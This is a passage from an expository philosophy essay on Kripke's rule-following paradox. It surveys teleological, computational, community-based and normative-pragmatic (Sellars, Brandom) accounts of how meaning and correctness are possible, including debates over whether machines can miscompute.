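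With Jones, the competing descriptions are harder to rule out. Perhaps his training gave him the purpose of writing the sum, or the answer his teacher would accept, or an answer that would keep him from being cheated in a shop. Usually one answer serves all three purposes, but if the teacher makes a mistake, the answer she would accept is not the sum. Each purpose could help explain why people learn arithmetic. Millikan could say that some of them are means to others, like the hoverfly's two rules, but she would still have to show that writing the sum is one of Jones's purposes.

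The remaining objection is that history seems irrelevant to what Jones means now. Donald Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. Such a copy of Jones would answer 125 as readily as Jones does, but it would have no ancestors or schooling. It would therefore have no purposes of Millikan's kind, and nothing it wrote could be a mistake. Margaret Gilbert suggested to Millikan that meaning may be puzzling precisely because it seems complete at a given moment. Millikan says she will not try to solve that puzzle, but she maintains that history alone makes an animal's behaviour right or wrong. This is not absurd, since an exact copy of a banknote that came about by chance would not be money. But unlike a banknote, the copy of Jones would seem to itself to mean plus.

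*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) raises a doubt about the whole approach. It argues that a follower of Darwin can say that hearts move blood round the body, but not that this is what they are *for*. Animals with efficient circulation tended to survive, and talk of purpose adds only a metaphor. Millikan can accept these facts and reply that such a history is what she means by a purpose. They disagree about whether that history is enough to make anything a mistake. A hoverfly that chases a pebble has failed by a standard that no observer or designer set, and a pocket calculator has no such standard. But the hoverfly does not treat the chase as a mistake, as a person who crosses out 1004 treats that answer.

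### An adding machine that never carries

A machine built by people seems a much simpler case, because the builders know what it is for. Suppose someone finds an old adding machine and enters 68 + 57. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, shows the 5 and loses the 1. Then it adds 6 and 5 to get 11, so it displays 115. It handles all other sums the same way.

One engineer says the machine is a broken adder. Another says it is working properly, and that a teacher had it built to show pupils what happens if they forget to carry. They open the case and find that nothing connects the units wheel to the tens wheel. They can now predict what the machine will do with the next sum, but they still can't tell whether a part is missing. The stub of a snapped lever would suggest that the machine is broken, but only because it would be evidence of how someone originally built it.

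Kripke discussed machines in a footnote to his 1982 book and at greater length in a 1984 lecture in Austria, which Burgess describes from a transcript. A machine malfunctions when it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and Kripke argues that malfunctioning is not a physical property of the machine. Strictly, a machine malfunctions only *considered as a machine for running a certain program*. The machine in the cupboard is malfunctioning considered as an adder, but working considered as a machine for adding without carrying. People rarely notice that they have to choose a program, because they usually know which one the designer intended. A machine that fell from the sky would have no designer whose intention could settle the choice.

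To find out which function a machine computes, one has to idealise its behaviour, ignoring breakdowns and asking what it would compute if nothing went wrong. But nobody can tell which events are breakdowns without already knowing which function the machine is supposed to compute. Buechner (2011) describes this circle in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. Edward Feser adds in *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) that, given an odd enough program, a machine with a stuck gear might be working correctly, and one whose gear ran freely might be faulty.

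Kripke's footnote starts from Wittgenstein's remarks on ideal and real machines in his writings on mathematics. Those remarks are close to Wittgenstein's point in the *Philosophical Investigations* (§§193–194) about treating a machine as a symbol of its own operation. A machine in a drawing cannot jam, just as the twenty-fifth square number cannot turn out to be 624. An engineer could draw two diagrams of the adding machine, one with a carrying lever and one without. The actual machine matches the second diagram, but it might still be a damaged copy of the first.

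### The brain as a computer that nobody designed

Kripke's target was *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam compared such states to the steps of a computer program. A mechanical adder carries a 1 by turning a gear and an electronic one by sending a pulse, but both steps play the same role in the calculation. On this view, Jones's brain is also running a program when he does arithmetic in his head. Kripke asks what makes it one program rather than another.

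His main example in the lecture is multiplication. A functionalist might say that Jones's brain is running a multiplication program if it gives the product of any two numbers. But brains have limited storage, and no device with fixed storage can multiply numbers of every size. (Such a device can add them, if it takes in the digits column by column, because it only has to remember whether to carry a 1.) A functionalist could instead compare the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with no limit on its storage. A real brain would then be an imperfect version of a Turing machine that multiplies, but it would also be an imperfect version of others, including one that computes *nultiplication*. This is Burgess's counterpart of quus, which gives the product when the numbers are smaller than some enormous *N*, and zero otherwise.

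For a calculator, the designer's intention would settle the question. But no human designed the brain, since any human designer would already have needed one. Burgess points out that even if a god designed it, that would not help us unless the god had also revealed what the design was for.

Natural selection is the obvious substitute for a designer. Feser reports Buechner's reply that for any program selection might have given us, another has equal survival value. This is a strong objection to a theory that counts a program as ours because it was useful to have. It is weaker against Millikan, because two programs that would have been equally useful need not explain equally well why our ancestors survived. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat is as warm as the same coat in another color, but its being red doesn't help explain why it is warm. Feser is more interested in Aristotle's idea that purposes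 belong to nature, but he thinks a materialist could not accept it.

*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge* (2026) takes Kripke's conclusion further. It argues that no physical thing can objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone, and so a naturalistic account of such rules fails. Millikan could accept the first claim if "physical properties" means the properties a thing has now, because an animal's ancestry is a natural fact about it but not one of its present properties. The argument therefore still has to show that history cannot supply what present physical properties lack.

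Burgess doubts that Kripke's argument refutes every kind of functionalism. Some functionalists, including Lewis, define mental states by their typical causes and effects, without mentioning programs. Burgess does not see how the gap between an ideal program and an imperfect machine would be a problem for them.

### A reply to the circle

Edward Stabler thought that Kripke's argument failed even against the computer version. On the standard account, a device computes a function if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that the state for each input causes the state for the correct output. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that a very minor and natural addition to this account avoids the circle.

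A reply of this sort could use the operating conditions that manufacturers already state for their products. Suppose a calculator gives correct sums when its battery supplies between 4.5 and 5.5 volts and the temperature is between 0°C and 40°C. We can list these conditions without mentioning addition or malfunction. If the display shows 115 when the battery has dropped to 3 volts, we can say that the calculator computes addition within its conditions and that this result falls outside them. To cover numbers too large for the calculator's memory, the list could also include the condition that it receives more memory of the same kind whenever a calculation needs it.

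The list of conditions is not circular, so the reply seems to refute the claim that nobody can say without circularity that a physical device computes addition. But someone could equally write a list that required a 3-volt battery, and the calculator might compute a different function under those conditions. Since neither list is false, the reply does not show why the answers at 5 volts set the standard for those at 3, which is the question Guardo asked about Jones sober and Jones on LSD. It also does not help with the machine in the cupboard, which fails to carry under any conditions one would normally list.

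### Whether computers can miscompute

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that any account of computation has to leave room for mistakes, just as an account of representation has to leave room for misrepresentation. His example in *The Importance of Miscomputation* (2015) is the fault that led Intel to recall its Pentium processor. In the best-known case, the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374, when the answer is 1.33382. If a device computes whatever function its behaviour fits, the chip made no mistake, and Intel had no reason to recall it. Piccinini thinks a computer is a mechanism with the *function* of transforming strings of digits according to a rule. It miscomputes when it malfunctions, or when its designer, programmer or user has made a mistake.

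Joe Dewhurst disagrees in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), using the example of an AND gate, a component that should produce a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. Suppose each input is either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is high when the inputs total more than 7.5 volts. If wear lowers that threshold to 2.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the AND gate has become an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned, but it still responds to voltages as its altered structure makes it respond, so he says it is computing OR correctly rather than computing AND badly. He attributes mistakes in design or programming to the people who made them. He also denies that such a component follows a rule in the way a person can choose to obey one.

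Dewhurst and Piccinini agree that the Pentium was defective, but they disagree about whether the standard belongs to the computing itself. Chris Tucker's proposal in *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018) makes it possible to accept part of each view. Tucker argues that what a system *actually* computes depends only on its internal organisation, while what it *should* compute depends on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when it computes one function but should be computing another. The machine in the cupboard computes addition without carrying, whoever built it. If its maker wanted an ordinary adder, it is also miscomputing.

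Tucker admits that on his view even a solar system may count as computing something. Piccinini avoids this result because he requires a computing system to have a function, and a solar system has none. Even on Tucker's view, though, a solar system that nobody has designed or put to use would have no standard to violate, so he need not say that Uranus miscomputed when it left its predicted path.

Tucker's separation of the two questions also helps with a dilemma that Fresco and Shagrir (2026) raise in *The Challenge of Miscomputation* for theories that define computing by a norm. If the norm is to compute addition in particular, a device that fails to add violates the norm and so is not computing at all. If the norm is only to compute some function, a device that computes the wrong one still satisfies it. Either way, a device cannot compute incorrectly. This is a serious difficulty for anyone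 who thinks the norm determines *whether* a device computes. For Tucker, the device's internal organisation determines that, and the norm is used only to judge the result.

Internal organisation may not be enough to determine what a device computes. If a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0, the unworn gate computes AND. If the labels are swapped, the same gate computes OR, because its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* argues that, where necessary, a system's function in its wider surroundings decides between such descriptions. Tucker leaves the choice of labels open because he identifies the computation with the pattern of voltages.

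The outside standards can also conflict. If the maker of the machine in the cupboard wanted an ordinary adder, and a teacher later bought it to show children what happens when they don't carry, the output 115 is a miscomputation by the maker's standard but not by the teacher's. Tucker accepts that a device can miscompute relative to one set of norms and not another. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes, and what that user would have to know. He leaves the question unanswered, but compares it to the question of who in a community decides what its words mean.

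## Correctness as agreement with a community

Kripke's solution to the paradox, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, depends on the people around Jones. A *straight* solution would identify a fact that makes Jones mean plus. Theories based on dispositions or biological purposes are attempts at one. Kripke instead proposes a *sceptical* solution, in which he grants that there is no such fact but argues that people can still say Jones means plus, because they never needed one. His model is David Hume, who could find no observable force linking a cause to its effect, and who explained talk of causes by people's habit of expecting one kind of event to follow another.

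### What people need in order to say that Jones means plus

On a familiar view, someone understands "the cat is on the mat" if she knows the conditions under which it would be true. If "Jones means plus" works the same way, some fact has to make it true, and the sceptic has ruled out every candidate. Kripke's Wittgenstein therefore stops explaining meaning by truth conditions for all sentences, not only those about meaning. He asks instead when people may appropriately assert a sentence, and how asserting it in those circumstances is useful to them.

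People are entitled to say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. He can make mistakes, but not bizarre ones. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would count against him, but 115 would not, because his neighbours can see that he was adding in the usual way and forgot to carry. Smith, who always forgets to carry, probably counts as meaning plus too. Dispositionalists found it hard to explain why Smith's answer of 28 to 19 + 19 is a mistake. On Kripke's account, Smith's neighbours say that he means plus because most of what he does matches what they do, and they say that 28 is wrong because they would answer 38.

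Kripke illustrates why this is useful with an example from the *Philosophical Investigations*. A customer gives a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer counts to five, handing over an apple at each number. The customer relies on the grocer to count as she does. When she tells a friend that the grocer means five by "five", she is telling the friend that he can rely on the grocer too. Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, adds that we should be careful about lending money to someone who means quus by "plus".

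On Kripke's account, people count one another as meaning plus because they agree on 125, rather than agreeing because they all mean plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats this agreement as a brute fact about human beings.

The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that agreement is too general. Jones agrees with his neighbours about "×" as well as "+", so agreement alone doesn't explain why they say that he means plus by "+", and not times. Miller suggests comparing Jones's answers with those that people give when they are disposed to say "'+' means addition". To count as meaning times, Jones would have to answer 3,876 to 68 + 57, as people would if they were disposed to say "'+' means times". People who mean plus can also say that Jones means quus, if his answers match those they would give if disposed to say "'+' means quaddition". The sceptical solution is then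 compatible with views like Donald Davidson's, on which speakers have to interact but need not mean the same things by their words.

### Being right and seeming right

Suppose that Jones has lived alone on an island since birth and uses "+" as a sign of his own. With nobody else's answers to go by, we could say "125 is correct" whenever he was confidently inclined to answer 125, which is exactly when we could say "125 seems correct to Jones". As Miller explains, this removes the difference between being right and seeming right. If Jones were equally confident about 5, 5 would be correct. Wittgenstein says of a similar case (§258) that whatever is going to seem right is right, which only means that we can't talk about "right" here.

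When Jones has neighbours, it is appropriate to say "125 is correct" if they are confidently inclined to answer 125, even if another answer seems right to him. Once his neighbours accept him as competent, they may take his word for which rule he is following without testing him again. Kripke can thus explain why speakers have some authority about what they mean without supposing that they observe a special fact about themselves.

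A solitary Jones could still change his mind. He might write 115 in the morning, replace it with 125 in the afternoon, and say he had made a mistake. But on this view, the only thing that favours 125 is that it seems right to him now.

### Three claims about agreement

People often run together three claims about rules and communities:

- The correct answer is the one that most people would give.
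- To say that someone is following a rule, we have to compare what she does with what other people do.
- Rules can exist only where there are practices of following them.

Kripke explicitly rejects the claim that 125 is the right answer because nearly everyone would give it. That would be the dispositional theory again, with a community in place of Jones, and he says that at least some of the same criticisms would apply. Crispin Wright's *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980) comes closer to accepting the claim. On his view there, an individual's use of a word is judged by what the community would agree on, but there is no standard for judging the community as a whole. The sociologist David Bloor also locates correctness in what groups do. *The Radical Reading of Wittgenstein* places Bloor and Kripke among readers who think that meaning is never settled in advance, or that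 people settle it anew each time they use a word.

The claim about comparison is Kripke's own. It concerns when people can say that Jones means plus, rather than what makes 125 the sum. Martin Kusch defends Kripke's argument for it in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006). In *Normativity and Community*, Kusch also argues for the stronger claim that rules, conventions and standards of correctness can exist only within communities.

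Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, defends the claim about practices as a reading of Wittgenstein and takes the practices to be social. A driver who comes to a signpost doesn't stop other motorists to ask which way they think it points. But if drivers generally disagreed about signposts, the signs would be useless. Following a rule doesn't involve checking that others agree, but there can be no rules unless people mostly agree.

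Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker accept that following a rule is a practice, but think one person alone could have such a practice. In their words, "the rule and nothing but the rule determines what is correct." Someone who doesn't write 1002 after 1000 is not following "add 2", whatever his neighbours do. Malcolm agrees, but says this doesn't explain what decides whether a particular step accords with the rule.

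Baker and Hacker also concede that without agreement there would be no *common* concept of addition. Malcolm points out that Wittgenstein said that without agreement "language would come to an end", not just shared language. The remark is good evidence of what Wittgenstein thought, but it doesn't show that he was right about someone living alone, who has nobody to disagree with.

### Whether a community is better off than Jones

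Blackburn (1984) argues in *The Individual Strikes Back* that the sceptic can say about a community everything he said about Jones. People have only ever done finitely many sums, and some numbers have too many digits for any group to add, even with computers. Their answers so far fit countless quus-like functions as well as they fit plus. Blackburn imagines a community whose members took their lessons in different ways, like the pupil of §185, but whose differences have not yet shown up. The sceptic can ask what makes our community different from that one.

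Kripke can reply that he never offered agreement as the missing fact, and that people simply do count one another as meaning plus when their answers match. Blackburn thinks Jones can then do the same for himself, because the members of a community are related to one another much as the successive moments of one person's life are. If a neighbour may treat Jones as following the same rule as she does, Jones may treat his earlier self the same way.

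Miller defines a community as two or more people who can talk to each other at a given time, so the moments of one life don't count as one. This definition reflects a real difference, because a neighbour can keep contradicting Jones, whereas Jones's earlier self can't object to anything, so his present judgment always prevails over his past one.

Blackburn answers that a solitary person can discover his mistakes in other ways. Suppose he names a recurring sensation and uses the name to predict what he will feel next. If his predictions fail, it would be ludicrous for him to think that whatever seems right to him is right. The failures do give him a reason to think he is fallible, but they show only that something went wrong. He still has to decide whether he misapplied the name or relied on a pattern that doesn't hold.

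### When everyone is wrong

Blackburn points out that agreement is not the standard of correctness for judgements, although it can be for notes played in an orchestra. A player who hits a C sharp while the other instruments are playing notes from the chord of C major is wrong by the standard of harmony with the rest. But if everyone around Blackburn suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 = 5, he would not be wrong to go on saying 125.

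Real communities have been wrong about arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places, and people accepted his figures until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson found that they were wrong from the 528th place. A defender of the claim about majorities could account for this case by saying that the correct answer is the one people would agree on after enough checking. But on that view, an answer that everyone kept reaching however often they checked could not be a mistake, which is the problem of Smith again for a whole society. Wright's early view accepts this consequence.

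Kripke is in a better position because he does not define the sum of two numbers by what people say. If Jones's neighbours all began to answer 5, we could say that 68 + 57 is still 125 and that they no longer mean plus. But they would say that Jones, who still answers 125, has stopped meaning plus. Kripke can describe the circumstances in which each side makes its judgement, but this does not show that our judgement is right.

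In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) doubts that people need to mention a community. They could say that Jones means plus if he has answered most questions so far with the sum. One might reply that a neighbour can check this only against her own answers. But if she knew she was drunk or becoming senile, she would not insist that Jones agree with her. She would want him to agree with the answers she gives when she adds reliably, which amounts to wanting him to give the sum.

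The sceptic would ask what "sum" means here, but Kripke cannot easily raise that objection, since he says that he too must describe people's practices in ordinary language. A defender of Kripke could still say that a neighbour's idea of when she adds reliably depends on other people's answers. People may learn whether they are reliable in this way, but that would not make agreement part of what they claim about Jones.

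Boghossian also thinks Kripke's conclusion goes beyond his evidence. Kripke says he is only describing the conditions under which people ascribe meanings. Even if people always do so by comparing speakers, this shows only that our own language is not solitary, which leaves open whether a solitary language is possible.

### The islander and the Rubik's cube

Michael Dummett imagined someone who has been alone on an island since birth. A Rubik's cube washes ashore, and he learns to solve it. He can do so whenever he likes, though perhaps only by consulting diagrams he has drawn. It's natural to say that he is following rules, although he has never met anyone who could agree with him.

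Kripke does not deny that a castaway alone on an island can follow rules. He says that when we think of the islander as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. Kripke denies that an individual *considered in isolation* follows rules, whether or not he is physically alone. Humphrey (1996), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language*, argues that critics who accuse Kripke of denying that any castaway can follow rules have missed this distinction.

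Blackburn finds the distinction unclear. He argues that we use our own criteria to decide whether the islander follows rules, but we also use them to decide whether his island has a tree on it, and the tree would be there whatever we thought. Miller, who is more sympathetic to Kripke, also has doubts. Even if imagining the islander as one of us let us say that he followed rules, this would not obviously show that he could follow them as he actually is.

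Kripke could reject the comparison with the tree because he thinks there is no fact about what the islander means, and so nothing for our criteria to detect. But he thinks the same about Jones and his neighbours, so the reply succeeds only if his general denial of facts about meaning does.

### Whether anyone can deny that there are facts about meaning

Boghossian, Miller and Anandi Hattiangadi have all argued that this denial undermines itself. The denial has two versions. An *error theory* holds that "Jones means plus" is meant to state a fact, but that all such statements are false, as most people now think accusations of witchcraft are. *Non-factualism* holds that "Jones means plus" is not meant to state a fact, any more than "Hurrah!" is.

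Boghossian argues that the error theory is wrong because it contradicts itself. If every statement that a sentence means something is false, then no sentence means anything. But a sentence without a meaning can't be false, so those statements can't be false either.

An error theorist could still recommend talking about meaning because it is useful, just as J. L. Mackie thought moral talk could be useful even though moral judgements are false. People would say "Jones means plus" only if his answers agreed with theirs in enough cases. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rule-following objects that this condition is itself a rule, and the error theory implies that nobody complies with rules.

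Most commentators read Kripke as a non-factualist, for whom someone who says that Jones means plus is expressing trust that he will answer as others do. Boghossian objects that non-factualists must treat truth as a real property, which some meaningful sentences cannot even be candidates for. On a *deflationary* view, to call a sentence true is just to assert it. Anyone who can say "Jones means plus" can therefore also say that it is true, which leaves no room to deny that the sentence is the kind of thing that can be true.

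But if truth is a real property, there must be a fact about whether a given sentence has it. "Snow is white" is true partly because of what it means. If there is no fact about what it means, there is no fact about whether it is true, so truth cannot be a real property. Non-factualism about meaning therefore both requires truth to be a real property and implies that it is not. This argument is especially awkward for Kripke's Wittgenstein, since Kripke attributes a deflationary view of truth to him.

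The Stanford article raises another difficulty. Suppose Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", which is appropriate if he plans to write one. A sceptic could suggest that it is really appropriate if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date, or a novel after it. Unless something rules this out, Glenn's words have no definite use. A non-factualist about ethics can assume that people's plans and attitudes have a definite content, but a non-factualist about meaning cannot, because he denies that there are facts about that content.

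Wright (1984) also doubted that such a view could apply to all language, since the sceptic's own conclusion is supposed to state a fact. Boghossian is less sure that this is a problem, because a non-factualist could say that the conclusion is merely assertible too.

Miller defends the sceptical solution against the objection that a sentence without truth conditions has no meaning, because the objection assumes the theory of meaning that Kripke gave up. But Miller thinks a harder problem remains. Blackburn tries to build moral truth out of the idea that some moral attitudes are better than others, so he starts with one standard and constructs another. Kripke has to start from what people are disposed to say, described without any standard, and end with a difference between correct and incorrect. Miller says this looks like trying to "conjure something out of nothing".

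*A new skeptical solution* (1999) denies that the approach refutes itself, but finds Kripke's version inadequate. It proposes that a sentence is assertible, roughly, if it facilitates cooperation. This explains why people would want to talk about meaning. Whether it explains correctness is less clear, because a grocer and a customer who both forget to carry a digit when adding up a bill can still cooperate, even though their total is wrong.

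### Facts of a different kind

George Wilson thinks Kripke's Wittgenstein does not deny that there are facts about meaning. He distinguishes two conclusions a reader might draw from the sceptic's argument. The *basic* conclusion is that no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for makes Jones mean plus. The *radical* conclusion is that nobody means anything by any word.

The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if we add what Wilson (1998), in *Semantic realism and Kripke's Wittgenstein*, calls *classical realism*. On this view, Jones's sign has a meaning only if he has first singled out a function, such as addition, and made it the standard for using the sign. Wilson argues that nobody can single out such a standard without already using language. He reads the sceptical solution as accepting the basic conclusion and rejecting classical realism. It can then be a fact that Jones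 means plus, but not because he chose a standard in advance.

Because this position does not deny all facts about meaning, the charge of incoherence does not apply to it. Wilson's reading also fits the deflationary view of truth, on which anyone who says that Jones means plus can add that this is a fact. It fits less well with Kripke's statement that there is "no such fact, no such condition" inside the mind or outside it. Wilson could reply that "such" refers only to the facts that classical realists want.

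Wilson suggests that what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". According to the Stanford article, Verheggen thinks Wilson rejects too little, because the paradox arises for any view on which standards come from things considered apart from how people describe them. Miller argues that the sceptic can repeat his challenge against Wilson's proposal, and Kremer argues that the proposal risks making correctness subjective. The pupil of §185 illustrates the worry about subjectivity. If later use settles what "add 2" meant, then nothing yet made 1004 wrong when he wrote it, and it would have been right if everyone had gone on to agree with him.

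## Correctness from mutual correction and accountability

When the pupil in §185 writes 1004 where his teacher would have written 1002, she tells him that he has gone wrong and expects him to correct it or explain himself. Kripke's account concentrates on whether people's answers match. Other philosophers think that standards of correctness come from how people respond when their answers differ, by correcting one another and asking for reasons.

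### Sellars on training a speaker

In *Some Reflections on Language Games*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1954) concludes that the initially plausible view of learning a language as learning to obey its rules is absurd as it stands. A rule about the word "red" is itself a sentence in a language for talking about words. A child would need that second language before she could obey the rules of the first, and a third before she could obey the rules of the second.

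One way to stop the regress is to require only that the child *conform* to the rules, that is, do what they call for, however she comes to do it. Sellars thinks this is not enough, because a person is playing a game only if she makes each move as a move in that game. Another way is to suppose that the mind can be aware of a rule before it has any words. Sellars replies that being aware of a demand is already a position in the game of reasoning, where people can be correct or mistaken, so the regress starts again.

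Sellars argues that something can happen because of a pattern even if the agent has no idea of the pattern. When a bee returns from a clover field, each wiggle occurs because it belongs to a dance, though the bee doesn't intend to perform the dance. This is because groups of bees that danced survived better, and later bees inherited the wiring. Sellars calls such behaviour *pattern-governed*, and suggests that rewards can shape a learner's behaviour as natural selection shaped the bees'.

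So far this resembles Millikan's account, but a child also has trainers who do have the pattern in mind. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) describes a parent who reasons that children ought to say "This is red" in front of red things, and that the parent therefore ought to do whatever will get them to say it. The parent's "ought" is an *ought-to-do*, a rule about how someone should act. The children's is an *ought-to-be*, a rule about how things should be, which can apply to what nobody decides to do. For example, it is correct to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, although feeling sorrow is not an action. A child's first "This is red" is correct in the same way, because it meets an ought-to-be, and she says it because her parents followed an ought-to-do when they trained her.

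At this stage we call her noises words only by courtesy. Much of her training is learning what not to say, such as "It is raining and it is not raining". Later she learns to talk about what people say, and can then criticise other speakers and herself. Only then can a wrong word count as a mistake for her as well as for her parents. Even so, she need not consult rules at every step. People normally infer "No non-mortals are men" directly from "All men are mortal". If they first work out that saying the one entitles them to say the other, they are reasoning about what they may say, which Sellars regards as a different activity.

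The teacher in §185 knows what her pupil ought to write, so Sellars can explain why 1004 is a mistake by her standard before it is a mistake by the pupil's own. But the sceptic would ask what makes "add 2" the rule she has in mind. Her own teacher may have trained her, but then the same question applies to that teacher. Sellars denies that language began with early humans who drew up its rules, so the first standards must have come from people who could not yet state any.

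### Brandom's case against rules and regularities

Robert Brandom tried to explain how this could happen in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He begins with an idea he finds in Kant, that judging something to be so means binding oneself to a law about what else to accept and reject. Kiesselbach explains in *Constructing Commitment* (2012) that the law is self-imposed. We can say that someone has failed to follow it only if she could, at least in principle, come to see the failure herself. If careful discussion never convinces her, and nothing else explains why, we have probably misunderstood which law she was following. By this test, a pupil who could never come to see anything wrong with 1004 was probably not trying to add two.

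Kant thought of these laws as explicit rules. Brandom calls this view *regulism* and rejects it because it leads to the regress of interpretations. Some acts must therefore be correct or incorrect in practice before anybody formulates a rule about them.

Brandom rejects *regularism*, the view that an act is correct if it fits the way people regularly behave, because past behaviour, like the pupil's examples, always fits many patterns. He calls this the gerrymandering problem. He doesn't think dispositions can single out the correct pattern either, because if they did, nothing a person was disposed to do could be a mistake. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, thinks he dismisses dispositions too quickly, and Warren's later theory does at least allow for occasional mistakes.

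Brandom instead holds that acts are correct or incorrect because people *treat* them that way. He imagines human-like creatures that cannot yet talk. They treat an act as wrong by beating the offender with sticks or keeping him away from a gathering. Later the penalties become symbolic, so that someone who breaks a rule may simply lose the right to do something else. Brandom calls being committed or entitled to something a *normative status*, and he explains such statuses by people's practical attitudes, meaning how they treat one another.

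### Keeping score on one assertion

Suppose John points at a tomato and tells Emma, "That's red." On Brandom's account, he has made himself responsible by committing himself to the tomato being coloured, taking up space and not being blue, whether or not he has thought about any of this. Emma understands him if she knows what he has committed himself to, what would entitle him to it and what is incompatible with it (Brandom, 2018).

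Emma keeps track of this on a kind of scorecard. A ball game usually has one official score, but here each speaker keeps her own score for everyone, including herself. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom calls this *deontic scorekeeping* ("deontic" means having to do with what people must or may do). John's act in speaking consists of the changes his words make to these scores.

Emma also has to consider whether John is entitled to his claim. If he sees well and the light is good, she will probably not challenge it, and may tell someone else, on John's authority, that the tomato is red. But if she remembers that she put a red bulb in the lamp, she can ask him how he knows. He might take the tomato to the window and look again. If he has no answer, he is still committed to the claim on her scorecard, but no longer entitled to it. If he goes on to say that the tomato is green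 all over, he has made two incompatible claims and must withdraw at least one.

Suppose Emma knows that the tomato is made of wax. In her view, John has committed himself to a piece of wax being red, though he would deny it. She can say that he thinks the thing on the table is a vegetable, but it is an ornament. The pronoun "it" lets them talk about the same object while disagreeing about almost everything about it. Kiesselbach notes that this gives Brandom a way to distinguish what a speaker thinks about an object from what is actually the case. Emma might be wrong about the wax, and John keeps score of her commitments too.

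A parrot could learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and might do so more reliably than John. Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, accepts that parrots, some machines and human observers share this ability to respond reliably to differences. He says that the parrot has *sentience* but lacks *sapience*. It does not understand that something red isn't green, and it can neither give a reason for saying "red" nor ask John for his. Its squawk therefore doesn't commit it to anything. (A language model can produce the inferences as well as the word, which makes its case harder than the parrot's.)

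### Whether attitudes can set a standard

A teacher can also correct someone wrongly. If she crosses out a child's 125 and writes 115, the child was still right. Being corrected is therefore different from being wrong, and Brandom seems to need a standard for correcting people rightly. He agrees that statuses depend on the attitudes it would be *proper* to adopt, not simply on the attitudes people actually adopt.

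Gideon Rosen compared this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. The statement is true, but it doesn't explain what makes the painting a Vermeer, because we can't tell whether an attribution is correct without knowing who painted it. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* similarly calls the opening chapter of *Making It Explicit* one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book.

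Hattiangadi argues that Brandom cannot explain what is proper by going back to the creatures with sticks, because their behaviour does not determine which commitments they are enforcing. Suppose one creature, John, makes the sounds "That's red", and another, Emma, later hits him. She may have been holding him to "That's not blue" or to "That's not grue". Emma cannot yet think, so she can't have had either sentence in mind, and her disposition to hit him fits both. Brandom's own argument against regularism therefore applies to her. If she could think about John's commitments, her thoughts would need standards of correctness too, and the regress would return.

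Hattiangadi considers several replies. Emma might perceive which commitments John has, but then those commitments would exist before anyone treated him as having them, which Brandom denies. Or we, describing the two creatures, might supply the standards by interpreting what they do, something like what an anthropologist has to do when visiting a strange community. But Brandom invented these creatures to show how standards could exist before anyone talked about them, so the standards can't depend on what we say. Brandom could also treat standards as basic and leave them unexplained, but he would then have to give up his claim to have met Wittgenstein's challenge. Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom has a sophisticated dispositional theory, and that it would be better to defend dispositionalism openly.

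Daniel Whiting's objection applies even if we let Brandom describe the creatures' behaviour as correct or incorrect from the start. Whiting argues that a norm stated without mentioning meaning fits many meanings. Suppose it is correct to say "tri" in front of three-sided figures and incorrect to say it elsewhere. We still could not tell whether "tri" means *three-sided* or *three-angled*, since the same figures are both. Brandom could answer that the two meanings permit different inferences, such as an inference to "it has sides". But this only adds a norm about another sound unless we already know what "sides" means to these speakers.

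Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is a normative notion and rejects Brandom's comparison of commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. One clear difference is that we normally assume people are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, but someone can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it.

### A comparison with money

Kiesselbach defends Brandom by comparing words with banknotes. A dollar note is valuable because many people are willing to exchange things for it. One person's willingness would not be enough, but once enough people trade, any of them can be wrong about what something is worth. Someone who says that a new Rolls-Royce is worth $1,000 is mistaken, even if she would refuse to pay more. People's attitudes create a standard that each of them can fail to meet, and we don't have to assume from the start that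 any of those attitudes are correct.

Kiesselbach adds that anyone who makes a claim about value takes part in the market. Suppose an economist studying a small market sincerely says a note is worth one loaf, when everyone else would give two loaves for it. The others will hurry to trade with her, and the price may move towards her figure. Claims about meaning can work the same way. A customer orders water and gets tea, because the waiter uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99% H2O. She tells him that in a restaurant the word means clear water. If he accepts this, her statement has helped make itself true, at least between the two of them. She could have adopted his usage instead, but in a large group that would split the language, so people usually call the odd usage wrong.

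This partly answers Rosen. The explanation is circular because the practice is circular, with each person adjusting to the others. But Hattiangadi had already questioned the comparison. Theories of money can take people's thoughts about money for granted, whereas Brandom is trying to explain how thoughts have content. Kiesselbach starts from dispositions to trade, which he thinks we can describe without mentioning standards. But these dispositions fit many patterns, as Emma's do.

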